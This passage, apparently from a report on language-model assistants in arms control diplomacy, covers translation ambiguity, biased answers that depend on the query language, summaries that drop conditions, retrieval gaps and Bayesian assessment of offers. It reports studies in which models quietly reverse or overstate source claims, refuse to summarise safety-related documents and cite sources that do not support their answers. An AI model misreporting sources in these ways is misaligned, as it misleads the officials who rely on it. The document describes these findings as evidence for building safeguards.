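Suppose a satellite photographs crates arriving at the depot. If the counterpart meant "deploy" and the principal has only seen "place", a permitted delivery looks like cheating. The opposite mistake would lead the principal to undervalue a promise to keep the missiles out of the region altogether.

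Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives "deploy" a probability of 70 percent and "place" 30 percent. If the software always picks the most likely token, every translation will use "deploy" and the reader will never see the alternative. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, there is about a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that at least one of ten translations will use "place". For a reading with a probability of only 2 percent, the chance is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Asking for several translations will therefore usually reveal common alternatives but often miss rare ones. The probabilities also depend heavily on how writers in the training data used these words, which may have little to do with what this counterpart meant.

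Chinese has no articles and usually doesn't mark plurals, so a model translating *xibu diqu* has to choose between "the western region" and "western regions". The Chinese word for an arms control inspection, *shicha*, is also the everyday word for a senior official's tour of a factory. Persian has a separate word for inspection, *bazresi*, but *bazdid* covers anything from a social call to a visit by inspectors. If the invented offer had used *bazdid*, a model could defensibly translate it as "three visits" or "three inspections", and the second sounds like a much bigger concession.

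Korean sentences often leave out the subject when the context makes it clear or the writer would rather not say. A Korean version of "given corresponding restraint" need not state whose restraint is meant. English can also be vague here, but a model aiming for natural English may write "if you show corresponding restraint", which would remove the possibility that the principal's allies have to show it too.

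### How treaty translators work

Once two governments are drafting a treaty, they have a slow but thorough way of dealing with such words. Berdy (2011), in *The Art of Diplomatic Translation*, interviewed Joseph Mazza, who then ran the State Department's translating division. Before the United States signs a treaty with Russia, one or two of his linguists put the Russian beside the English and go through them word by word, looking for discrepancies. When they find one, they usually send it back to the negotiators, who take it up with the other side. This typically takes several rounds. (The "reset" button, Mazza said, had not gone through his office.)

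Diplomats use the term "conforming" for checking that a treaty's different language versions agree. The Dartmouth's *Prof. takes on international treaties* (2010) describes how Deborah Garretson, a professor of Russian, did this for New START in Geneva. She had to look at every word, find out how earlier treaties had handled it, and discuss her concerns with the Russian delegation. A lawyer helped her follow the changes, and specialists explained the language of particular provisions. A language model could do much of this work. It could process both texts together and search the earlier treaties faster than Garretson could. But it could not ask the Russian delegation what they meant, which is how a conformer settles cases the documents leave open.

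The result is a pair of parallel texts with equal standing. US State Department rules require two originals of every bilateral agreement, one for each government, and each original must contain the full text in every language of signature. Article 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make and interpret treaties, then governs what happens if the versions differ:

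- Each authenticated text is equally authoritative, unless the parties have agreed that one of them prevails.
- Any other translation counts as authentic only if the treaty or the parties provide for it.
- Readers presume that a term has the same meaning in every authentic text.
- If a comparison reveals a difference, the interpreter first tries to remove it with the ordinary rules in Articles 31 and 32, which look at the words in context, the treaty's purpose and, where needed, its drafting history. If that fails, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of that purpose.

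Lawyers disagree about how many language versions of a treaty an interpreter must compare. *Reconciling Divergent Meanings in the Interpretation of Multilingual Treaties* (Hansen-Lohrey, 2025) describes the range of views. Some scholars would consult a second language only when the first is unclear. Kuner expects discrepancies to be the norm and would consult two or three texts even in routine cases. Dörr reads the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties as requiring a comparison of all the authentic texts, though he accepts that a routine reading may rely on one. Hansen-Lohrey's own example is an African refugee treaty that protects people who flee events "seriously disturbing public order". The English, French and Arabic terms are literal equivalents, but the French *ordre public* is broader than "public order" and the Arabic term is broader still, so the choice of language affects who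 counts as a refugee. She proposes looking first for a meaning common to all the texts, then adjusting the meanings to bring them closer together, and choosing the one that best serves the treaty's purpose only as a last resort.

Lawyers can disagree about what a clause means even when they have two authentic texts. The Cambridge International Law Journal describes three arbitrations against Turkmenistan that depended on whether an investor had to go to the local courts first. The English and Russian versions of the clause were equally authoritative but seemed to differ. None of the arbitrators spoke Russian, and the three tribunals reached three different conclusions. A principal who relies on an assistant because nobody in the delegation reads the counterpart's language is in much the same position as those arbitrators.

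The invented offer has even less protection, because Article 33 applies to treaties and nobody has signed one. The only original is in the counterpart's language, and the assistant's English version has no standing. The exact wording could still matter years later. If the talks produce a treaty with an unclear clause, Article 32 lets interpreters consult the preparatory work, which may include the early proposals. The original is therefore worth keeping on file with the translation and a note of anything the translator was unsure about.

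Early offers also carry signals that a smooth translation can erase. Mazza gave the example of a letter that closes with assurances of the writer's "high consideration" when the previous one had "highest consideration", which signals a subtle change. He also wanted his translators to give leaders clean English that doesn't sound translated, and these two aims conflict. A model that turns stock diplomatic phrases into ordinary English would make the letter easier to read but could lose the hint.

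### What an agreed glossary can settle

Governments and scientists have tried to fix some meanings in advance. The National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, which American and Chinese scientists published in 2008, has about 1,000 terms. Most entries only pair an English term with a Chinese one. The scientists wrote a shared definition when a term had one meaning in one language but several possible translations in the other. When a term had several meanings within a single language, they gave the interpretations a reader might meet. According to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009), one of the hardest entries was "assassin's mace", a Chinese expression for a trump card or surprise weapon.

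The National Academies credit this project with leading to an official glossary by the P5, the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The P5 set up a working group in 2011, coordinated by China, and published the first edition in 2015. The second edition (P5, 2022) added 60 terms, each defined in English, Chinese, French and Russian.

These glossaries would be useful to give an assistant, as entries in the second P5 edition show. Its Russian term for a missile's reentry vehicle, the part that survives the fall through the atmosphere, is *boyegolovka*. The entry just before it, on dismantling nuclear warheads, uses *yadernaya boyegolovka* for "nuclear warhead". An offer to remove ten *boyegolovki*, without the adjective, could therefore refer to reentry vehicles or to the nuclear warheads inside them. In the entry on inspections, the English version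 has "agreement or arrangement", while the French version has a qualifier stating that the arrangement is not legally binding. The French drafters probably added this because a reader might otherwise take *arrangement* to mean a binding deal.

Usage also changes over time. In the 2022 glossary, *he anquan* means nuclear safety (preventing accidents) and *he anbao* means nuclear security (preventing theft and sabotage). But the Chinese title of the 2008 glossary uses *he anquan* for "nuclear security". An assistant that applied the newer convention to an older Chinese document could mistranslate a promise to prevent theft and sabotage as a promise to prevent accidents.

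The P5 disclaimed any legal force for their definitions, which don't change the meaning of a term in any agreement or commit anyone to a position. The definitions also leave many details unsettled. For example, an on-site inspection gives the inspecting party access to specified facilities "in accordance with the relevant agreement or arrangement". So even if the counterpart changed "visits" to "on-site inspections", the principal would still have to negotiate how much notice to give and whether the host can refuse. Neither "visit" nor "deploy" is among the 60 terms added in 2022.

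### Correct words, different ideas

"Deterrence" is the standard translation of the Chinese *weishe*. In English-language strategy, deterrence means stopping an adversary from doing something by making it fear the consequences, while compellence means forcing it to do something it would rather not do. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Evolving Chinese Thinking About Deterrence*, *weishe* has both dissuasive and coercive aspects, and Chinese nuclear weapons serve both purposes.

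The 2008 glossary pairs "deterrence" with *weishe*, which it defines as preventing action through fear of the consequences, and gives compellence a separate Chinese term, *weibi*. This convention is sensible for a meeting where everyone has agreed to use it, but a Chinese general writing for other Chinese generals may not follow it. Suppose the invented offer came with a covering note that the counterpart would "maintain effective *weishe* in the west". An American who reads "effective deterrence" will probably find this reassuring, or at least routine, but the writer may have meant that the missiles already there will keep pressuring a neighbour over a border dispute.

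This warning can be taken too far. A reader who has learned from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, that *weishe* includes coercion may begin to see threats in ordinary statements about deterrence. Only context can show which sense a writer means, and it is sometimes ambiguous.

The usual Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, comes from a verb meaning to hold back. It is also the standard Russian translation of "containment", the American Cold War policy of stopping the spread of Soviet power. When Russian diplomats complain about the West's *sderzhivanie* of Russia, they usually mean that the West is trying to keep Russia weak. Translating the phrase as "Western deterrence of Russia" makes the complaint sound like a description of a policy that most Western readers would regard as legitimate.

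Russian strategists also use *sderzhivanie* more broadly than Americans use "deterrence". Russia's 2015 national security strategy listed political, diplomatic, economic and informational measures alongside military ones under strategic *sderzhivanie*. A proposal to discuss "mutual deterrence" could therefore bring sanctions and broadcasting into talks that the principal thought were about missiles. *Sderzhannost*, a noun from the same root, means restraining oneself rather than someone else, and it would be a natural choice for the "corresponding restraint" in the invented offer.

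The Korean dispute is over a phrase that everyone translates the same way. At the Singapore summit in June 2018, North Korea committed to work towards the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". American officials generally described this as North Korea giving up its nuclear weapons. That December, North Korea's state news agency objected in a commentary that the peninsula includes the South, where American forces are stationed. The agency said denuclearization also meant removing the American nuclear threat to North Korea, and that this had to happen first.

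The North Korean reading had some basis. In their 1992 joint declaration, both Koreas promised not to possess or deploy nuclear weapons, so the phrase had always covered the whole peninsula. But the United States had withdrawn its own nuclear weapons from the South in 1991, and the declaration did not require it to stop protecting South Korea with weapons based elsewhere. A reader with the older documents could have seen that "of the Korean Peninsula" might require more than North Korean disarmament. How much more was a matter for negotiation, and the leaders signed before their governments had settled it.

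A common check on a translation is to have someone else translate it back and compare the result with the original. This would have caught the "overload" button, but it would miss the cases above, because *weishe* becomes "deterrence" and "deterrence" becomes *weishe* again. A good current model can explain the difference between the two ideas if someone asks, but a delegation that sees only the familiar English word has no reason to ask.

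### How good machine translation is now

In 2011 Mazza told Berdy that the State Department had not found any machine translation that worked. Models have become much better since then, and the main public record of their progress is an annual competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models as graders of translation, cites the organisers' reports for 2024 and 2025. Their subtitles describe the state of the field fairly well: "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet" in 2024, and "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets" in 2025.

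Translation competitions have mostly used news, social media posts, speech and fiction. There doesn't seem to be a public test on draft arms control proposals, and a high score on news articles isn't a very good guide to how well a model would translate them. A model can get an excellent average score by translating 99 of 100 sentences perfectly, even if it translates "may" as "will" in the other, which could be the only sentence that matters in an offer.

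It is also hard to know when a translation is good. Two common schemes ask bilingual people to mark the errors in a translation and rate how serious each one is. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared models with people on both schemes. On some of the tasks, the models' ratings matched human ratings about as closely as human ratings matched each other. This is encouraging for a delegation that wants a second model to check the first. But according to the same paper, human graders are unreliable because they differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency, so matching their level of agreement may not be a high standard.

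### When the language of the question changes the answer

Delegations will also ask the assistant about the offer, for instance whether the counterpart has a reasonable claim to the islands where it keeps its missiles. The answer may depend on the language they ask in. In an early test, *This Land is Your, My Land*, Li and colleagues asked models about disputed territories in the languages of the countries that claim them, such as Chinese, Vietnamese and Tagalog for the Spratly Islands. The answers were often inconsistent.

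*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) separates two possible causes of bias. Model bias comes from the training data and tends to follow the model's main language, whatever language the user writes in. Inference bias, as the paper calls it, occurs when a model leans towards the views common in the language of the query. The study tests for both biases using simple factual questions and four disputes among Korea, China and Japan.

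Both effects seem to show up in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), whose results now include models from 2026. It asked each model about American–Chinese disputes in English and Chinese, framing the questions in two opposite ways in case the wording biased the answers. The table gives average scores for six of the eleven models on China's claims in the South China Sea. Judging by the Chinese models' scores, lower scores are closer to Beijing's position.

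| Model and country of developer | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (US) | 1.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat (US) | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 (US) | 0.20 | −1.79 |
| Mistral Small (France) | 0.41 | −1.32 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (China) | −0.38 | −2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (China) | −1.73 | −1.91 |

All eleven models scored lower in Chinese than in English, by about 1.3 points on average. The score of DeepSeek's model hardly fell because it was already near the bottom in English, which looks like model bias. Grok's score fell by two points, so most of its leaning in Chinese came from the language of the question. The American Grok model scored close to DeepSeek's in Chinese, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to what a user will get.

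Several of the eleven models are small and cheap, and stronger ones have come out since, so the exact figures may not apply to an assistant that a ministry would buy. The result also concerns opinions on a famous dispute, which is quite different from interpreting a clause about missiles. It does not show what happens when a delegation gives the model a Chinese document and asks about it in English, which is probably the most common case.

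Studies of this kind also rely on translation. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) questions models about local disputes in the languages of the countries involved, such as Turkish and Greek for the Aegean islands. It uses machine translation to write the questions, translates the answers into English, and has another language model decide which side each answer takes. Any of these steps could have produced some of the apparent changes of opinion.

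Models also have cultural defaults on questions that involve no dispute. In a 2024 study, Tao and colleagues gave OpenAI's models questions from international surveys of values and compared the answers with those of people around the world. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's real ones in most cases, but not all. These were older models, and survey questions about trust or religion are very different from questions about missile policy. Still, the results give some reason to expect that a model asked what a "reasonable" government would mean by an offer will answer as if that government were Western unless told otherwise.

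A delegation can easily check for the language effect by asking the model the same question in both languages and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, either could be the biased one. The answer in the counterpart's language may be closer to how the counterpart's officials see the matter, which is useful to know even if those officials are wrong.

### What a small delegation gains

Mazza's office had 20 staff translators and about 450 contractors. A Geneva mission with five diplomats may have nobody who reads Korean or Persian. It would normally wait for a translation from its capital, borrow one from an ally, or rely on the counterpart's English version. The last option is risky because the counterpart may have chosen English words that sound better than the original.

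With an assistant, such a mission can work from the original the same afternoon. It can ask for a literal version and a readable one side by side, and for a list of every word that could reasonably have been translated differently, with how each alternative would affect the obligation. For the invented offer, that list would start with *razmeshchat*. A human translator working overnight on deadline may not have time to write such a list, and Mazza complained of clients who wanted the translation immediately and without a review.

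The assistant may still miss an ambiguity or invent one, so a linguist should check at least the words that define the obligation. A short offer may contain only five or six of these, and the mission can send them to its capital with a specific question, which is a much smaller request than a full translation. It can also ask the counterpart directly about the most important one: "When you write *razmeshchat*, does that include missiles in storage?"

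## Summarising the offer and checking it against past positions

Once the delegation has a translation it trusts, the principal needs a short summary of the offer and a comparison with the counterpart's past positions. Language models do both quickly. Their mistakes often look minor, such as a dropped condition or a slightly firmer verb, but conditions and exact wording may matter most in an arms control offer.

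Suppose the assistant condenses the invented offer to "Counterpart will freeze missiles in the west and accepts three inspections a year." The original wording was "ready to consider up to three visits". The summary changes a willingness to talk into an acceptance, a maximum into a fixed number, and visits into inspections. It also omits the words "at agreed places" and both conditions on the freeze. A principal who reads only this line might treat three inspections as settled and tell the delegation to press for six. When the counterpart replies that it never accepted any inspections, it will seem to be backing out, as Kennedy seemed to Soviet leaders in 1963.

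### How summaries lose conditions

A model writes a summary the same way it writes a translation. It has learned to summarise mostly from general writing, where readers mainly want to know who did what, so it is probably prone to cutting a phrase like "given corresponding restraint".

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured a similar problem in science by checking 4,900 summaries from ten models for conclusions broader than those in the source. One source had found that a diabetes drug, at either of two weekly doses, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3's summary omitted the doses and the time limit, describing the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases,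 depending on the model and the instructions. For full articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries by medical experts. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts in this respect.

Those ten models are now old, but newer ones have a related fault. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then checked whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. The table shows the largest model they tested from each of three developers.

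| Model | Science rewritten as news: certainty changed | Of all sentences, became more certain | Radiology paraphrased: certainty changed | Of all sentences, became more certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Most of the changes made the sentence sound more certain, though GPT-5.4's news versions more often sounded less certain. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged how certain the sentences sounded. Its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual's did, but people agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

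Turning "ready to consider" into "accepts" is very like turning "may cause" into "causes", although the first overstates what a state has promised and the second overstates how sure a scientist is. Researchers have measured how often models change the certainty of scientific claims, but there seems to be no equivalent measurement for promises. The style of the summary also seems to matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48 percent of scientific sentences when it paraphrased them and 75 percent when it rewrote them as news. A one-line headline for a minister is closer to news than to paraphrase, so it may be riskier.

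Telling the model to be careful does not reliably make its summaries more accurate. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of an overgeneralised summary roughly doubled. Belem and colleagues had more success with specific instructions, including one to keep the original degree of certainty. These instructions cut the rate of changes in certainty from 64 to 42 percent in news rewriting and from 51 to 40 percent in paraphrasing. Results also differed for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At the lowest temperature, Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer overgeneralisations, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty.

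An offer usually goes through several summaries on its way up, from the delegation's cable to the ministry's note to a line in the principal's morning brief. With the radiology sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 percent of them after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. With the scientific sentences, most of the damage came in the first paraphrase. It is safer to write each new summary from the original texts than to summarise a summary, or to have the assistant revise one running paper on the counterpart's position after every session. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 gradually lost content as it repeatedly handled a document, and that longer documents lost more. A document of 10,000 tokens scored only 59.9 percent for preservation by the end.

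### When the model thinks the source is wrong

A delegation needs to know what the counterpart claims, even when the claim is false. Suppose a technical annex lists a missile's range as 900 kilometres, but outside experts put it at 1,500. The low figure may be the first sign that the counterpart means to keep that missile out of the deal, and the delegation will miss it if the assistant omits the figure or corrects it without saying so.

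*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models summarise documents less faithfully when the central claim contradicts the model's beliefs. It used 940 pairs of short documents that were identical except for that claim, which fitted the model's beliefs in one and contradicted them in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised faithfully 99 percent of the time when the claim fitted its beliefs, but only 66.7 percent when it didn't. On safety-related topics it often refused to summarise at all, which a user would at least notice. One version of Tulu 3, an open-weight model, reversed the source's claim without indicating the change in 46.9 percent of its summaries on such topics.

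When simply asked for a summary, every model was faithful at least 86.6 percent of the time on political and other contested subjects, where the models had no firm belief. Many diplomatic claims are of this kind, so the problem may mostly affect technical and historical facts. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to reason step by step first, its score on contested subjects fell to 30.7 percent, largely because it began treating the documents as fiction or satire. The test documents were artificial, and the model would probably do this less often with real diplomatic notes.

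### Searching the record

Some models can take in about a million tokens at once. That is several long books, but a ministry's files are much larger. If the State Department's 6,300 cables a day averaged only 500 tokens each, one day's cables would come to more than three million. The assistant therefore needs retrieval, which usually works like this:

1. Software splits every document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and labels each with its date, author and status. A signed statement and a remark over dinner should not count equally.
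2. An embedding model, a relative of the language model, turns each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages about similar things get similar lists.
3. The embedding model does the same to the question. The search program ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's, often adding an ordinary keyword search for exact terms such as a missile's designation.
4. The software puts the best ten or twenty passages into the language model's input, next to the offer.
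5. The language model matches each clause of the offer with the earlier wording and lists the changes, citing the document behind each one.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If *q* is the question's list of numbers and *p* the passage's, it is

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

and it equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The measure is good at picking out passages on the right subject and much worse at telling a promise from its opposite, because "we will deploy" and "we will not deploy" are about the same thing. The splitting can do harm too. If one passage ends with "we will accept two visits a year" and the next begins "once sanctions end", the search may fetch the promise without its condition. Letting the passages overlap reduces this risk.

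Suppose the record contains a paper the counterpart handed over last spring: "For five years, we will not test or deploy intermediate-range missiles in the western region, and will accept two visits a year." A useful comparison would look like this.

| Subject | Spring paper | New offer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | "For five years" | "For the duration of the talks" | The counterpart can now end the pledge by leaving |
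| Condition | None | "given corresponding restraint" | Added |
| Banned activity | "test or deploy" | "deploy" | Testing dropped |
| Missiles covered | "intermediate-range missiles" | "new intermediate-range missiles" | Narrower |
| Visits | "will accept two" | "ready to consider up to three" | Higher number, weaker promise |
| Places | Not limited | "at agreed places" | The host can refuse a location |

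The number of visits has risen from two to three, but the counterpart has retreated in every other respect. A hurried reader might notice only the extra visit and report progress. The assistant is most useful for catching the retreats, since people find it tedious to compare near-identical clauses and are apt to skip the word "new". It could, for example, flag the missing "of any kind" in the Leap Day deal.

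### What a delegation gains

The clearest benefit of using a language model for this work is speed. In *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 fill in templates that aid workers use to prepare for negotiations in conflict zones. One template separates the facts and principles both sides accept from those they dispute. Negotiators took a week or more to complete a template, and GPT-4 took seconds. In the one case where practitioners' versions were available for comparison, GPT-4's versions had an average cosine similarity to them of 0.92 to 0.93. This shows that they covered the same topics, but it is weak evidence that they were right, because "accepts three inspections" and "ready to consider up to three visits" would probably also score as fairly similar, though only the first is a commitment.

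Ma and colleagues also interviewed 13 experienced humanitarian negotiators and showed them a video of the tool at work. The negotiators wanted help with long, disorganised documents and with ideas for new arguments, and they thought a model could point out gaps in what they knew. "I hope I have this right now," one said. Their worries included confidentiality, Western bias and relying on the tool too much. They had volunteered for the interviews and had not used this tool in a live case, so their enthusiasm is better evidence that negotiators want such a tool than that it works.

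A model can also help with countries that a delegation has never followed. For *Large Language Models and International Law*, the American law professors Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT and Meta AI which legal rules various states accept, and got more than forty pages of answers in under forty minutes. When asked about torture, ChatGPT returned Nigeria's treaty commitments and a 2017 Nigerian law, along with complaints that the government did not enforce it. A first draft like this could give a mission of five diplomats some preparation for an informal meeting when it would otherwise have none.

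The answers became less reliable when the professors asked for evidence. ChatGPT's original answer was that Australia objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles, but its sources showed only that Australia supported a limit of twelve miles for itself. When pressed, it gave a new answer that there was no such objection. Its only source for the views of ten states in the Global South on responsibility for armed groups was a report about violence and discrimination against gay and transgender people in Africa. Deeks and Hollis suggest treating the model like a student researcher, whose work is a good starting point but needs checking.

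The models had no negotiating record to search. Giving them one should make inventions like these less common, but a model can still cite a real document that doesn't support its claim. A simple safeguard is to require a word-for-word quotation with every citation and have ordinary software check that the quotation appears in the document. A person then only has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim. A delegation should certainly do this before telling its counterpart "you accepted this in 2019".

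For *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had a model retrieve information from the full texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine. The model picked out the main issues, such as territory and security guarantees, and these matched what scholars of how wars end would expect. It was worse at turning these issues into terms. Its most ambitious draft had Ukraine and Russia sign a mutual defence pact. A version meant to suit Ukraine better kept the country "nonaligned" while leaving it free to join NATO later. CSIS also found that the output had little detail about monitoring and verification, detail that makes up a large part of arms control negotiations. The project did not test whether a model can track changes in one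 state's wording from draft to draft.

Retrieval can also be useful just for deciding what people should read. In 2023, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory used topic modelling, an older technique that groups words which tend to occur together, to look for signals to Moscow in presidential directives from Reagan to Clinton. *Assessing the Applicability of Natural Language Processing to Traditional Social Science Methodology* (LeMay, Lane and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program and the human analysts both found relevant documents but disagreed about some. A current language model would probably do better, but any tool that narrows down the documents may discard something an analyst would have kept.

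In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, an article in the magazine Arms Control Today, Pan and Cheng (2025) make a broader case for language models. Their main concern is that AI could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. They propose taxing developers according to that risk and giving them credit for useful tools, such as models that flag controlled goods, investigate buyers and search huge numbers of transactions for anomalies. They do not discuss reading an adversary's offer. Searching more records than staff could read is similar to checking an offer against past positions, but an export officer has a published list of controlled goods to search for, whereas a negotiator may not know which phrase from eight years ago will matter.

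### What the search can miss

Research on long documents suggests that finding the right passage is often harder than understanding it. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 percent on questions that need only one fact from the document. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test with very long documents, found that retrieval helps when it returns a few relevant pages but can make answers worse when it misses a necessary page or adds distracting ones.

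A negotiating record is harder to follow than most documents because it is a long argument in which the meaning of one statement depends on which earlier statement it answers. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tests a comparable skill using online discussion threads. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0 percent with the whole thread in its input and 66.7 percent when it reasoned step by step. Newer models may well do better, but a delegation should not assume that the assistant has followed an exchange correctly just because it was given the full record.

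Missing documents cause a quieter kind of error. Suppose the principal asks whether the counterpart has ever defined "the western region", and the delegation thinks it as likely as not that a definition exists. If the search would find an existing definition 80 percent of the time and it finds nothing, Bayes' rule puts the chance that one exists at

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6, or about 17 percent.

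If half of the old files were never scanned, the search would find an existing definition only 40 percent of the time, and the chance that one exists despite a blank result would be about 38 percent. The assistant would return the same blank result if every file had been scanned, so "The counterpart has never defined the region" is a much stronger claim than the search supports. A better report would be "No definition found in 2,140 documents; the files from the 2014 talks are missing."

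### Noticing what the offer leaves out

Models are also poor at spotting what is missing from a text, even when they have the original to compare it with. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gives a model a complete document, such as a poem, and a copy with some lines removed, then asks which lines are missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that models were good at spotting added material, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9 percent on omissions. This is probably because a model works by relating the words in its input to each other, and a gap contains no words. An ordinary file-comparison program finds missing lines easily, so a delegation with two drafts in the same language should run one first and ask the model only to explain the differences.

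That doesn't work when the two texts are worded differently, as an offer and an older treaty usually are. Fox and colleagues studied a comparable case in medicine. They gave a model the transcript of a consultation and a note summarising it, and asked whether the note was sound. The model scored a flawed note below a correct one 79 to 94 percent of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing, where chance is 50 percent. A companion study, *One note in three* (2026), found that rewording the instructions did not fix this.

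Splitting the task in two helped. The model first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9 percent of the notes that had an omission and 6.2 percent of the complete ones. A more cautious version flagged 24.6 and 2.7 percent, so both missed most omissions. However, the original checks ran on a model with its reasoning turned off to save money, and a delegation could afford to spend far more on a single offer. People are not especially good at this either. In another study, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of omissions, roughly the same share as for other errors.

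For an arms control offer, specialists can write the list of questions themselves from earlier treaties. The questions would include how long the pledge lasts, what ends it, whether it covers production, testing, storage and missiles already in place, where the region's boundary runs, how much notice inspectors must give and whether the host can refuse them. The assistant answers each question with a quotation or "not stated". For the invented offer, most answers would be "not stated". A short text and an expert's list should make this easier than the medical task, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

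Both of the improved methods in Fox and colleagues failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The same could easily happen here, because an offer often arrives with a speech or a covering letter. If the counterpart's foreign minister talks warmly about "inspections" in the speech, the assistant may tick that item even though the offer includes none. The delegation should run the list on the text of the offer alone.

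With the list and the comparison done, the assistant could give the principal something like this:

> The other side offers not to deploy new intermediate-range missiles in "the western region" while the talks last, provided there is "corresponding restraint". They do not say whose restraint they mean or where the region ends. They are willing to discuss up to three visits a year, at places both sides agree on, but have not accepted any. The offer does not mention production, testing, storage or missiles already in place. It drops the five-year term and the ban on testing that were in the spring paper.

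This is more than twice as long as the offer, which is only 35 words and has little to cut. The principal could read both in under a minute. Summarising saves more time on the forty-page annex, but omissions are also much harder to spot there.

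## Judging whether the offer is serious

A good summary describes what the counterpart has offered, but not whether the counterpart means it. Here, an offer is serious if the counterpart intends to keep its promises once the principal accepts, and a bluff otherwise. Intentions aren't written in the text, so the delegation has to infer them from evidence.

### What an offer of inspections is worth as evidence

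Suppose the counterpart had offered real inspections instead of "up to three visits a year at agreed places". Inspectors could go to any site in the western region at short notice, and the host could not refuse them. Before the offer arrived, the principal thought there was a 20 percent chance that the counterpart was serious. The delegation estimates that a serious state would offer such inspections 60 percent of the time, and a bluffing state 20 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and Bayes' rule gives

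P(serious | inspections offered) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43 percent.

If 100 states were in the counterpart's position, 20 would be serious and 80 would be bluffing. Twelve of the serious states and 16 of the bluffing ones would offer real inspections, so 12 of the 28 states making the offer would be serious. The offer therefore raises the probability that the counterpart is serious from 20% to about 43%, but a bluff is still more likely because there were four times as many bluffing states as serious ones.

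The covering letter might also say that the counterpart is "deeply committed to peace in the region". A serious state and a bluffing one would each write this perhaps 90 percent of the time, so the probability that the offer is serious stays at 43 percent. It would also stay at 43 percent if each kind of state used the phrase only 5 percent of the time, even though a rare phrase may look striking.

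### Why the figure is softer than it looks

The arithmetic is easy, but the 60 percent and the 20 percent are guesses. A bank can estimate how often honest and dishonest borrowers offer collateral because it has records of thousands of loans. Nobody has a similar list of arms control offers, each marked as serious or not, and even well-documented cases are still disputed. It is still unclear, for example, whether Gorbachev meant "laboratory" flexibly at Reykjavik.

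Officials can also disagree about the guesses for good reasons. A serious state may refuse inspections because it fears spies, as Moscow did in 1962, which would lower the 60 percent estimate for serious states. A bluffing state may offer them because it expects the principal to refuse or the talks to collapse before the first inspector arrives, which would raise the 20 percent estimate for bluffing states. A cheating state risks fairly little by offering inspections until the inspectors arrive. The table shows the probability that the counterpart is serious under different guesses, with a starting probability of 20 percent in every case.

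| | Bluffing state offers inspections 10% of the time | 20% of the time | 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious state offers them 40% of the time | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| 80% of the time | 67% | 50% | 33% |

An honest analyst might not want to have to prove any of these nine wrong, and the starting point is also open to argument. A principal who began at 10 percent would end at 25 percent with the original likelihoods, and one who began at 40 percent would end at 67 percent.

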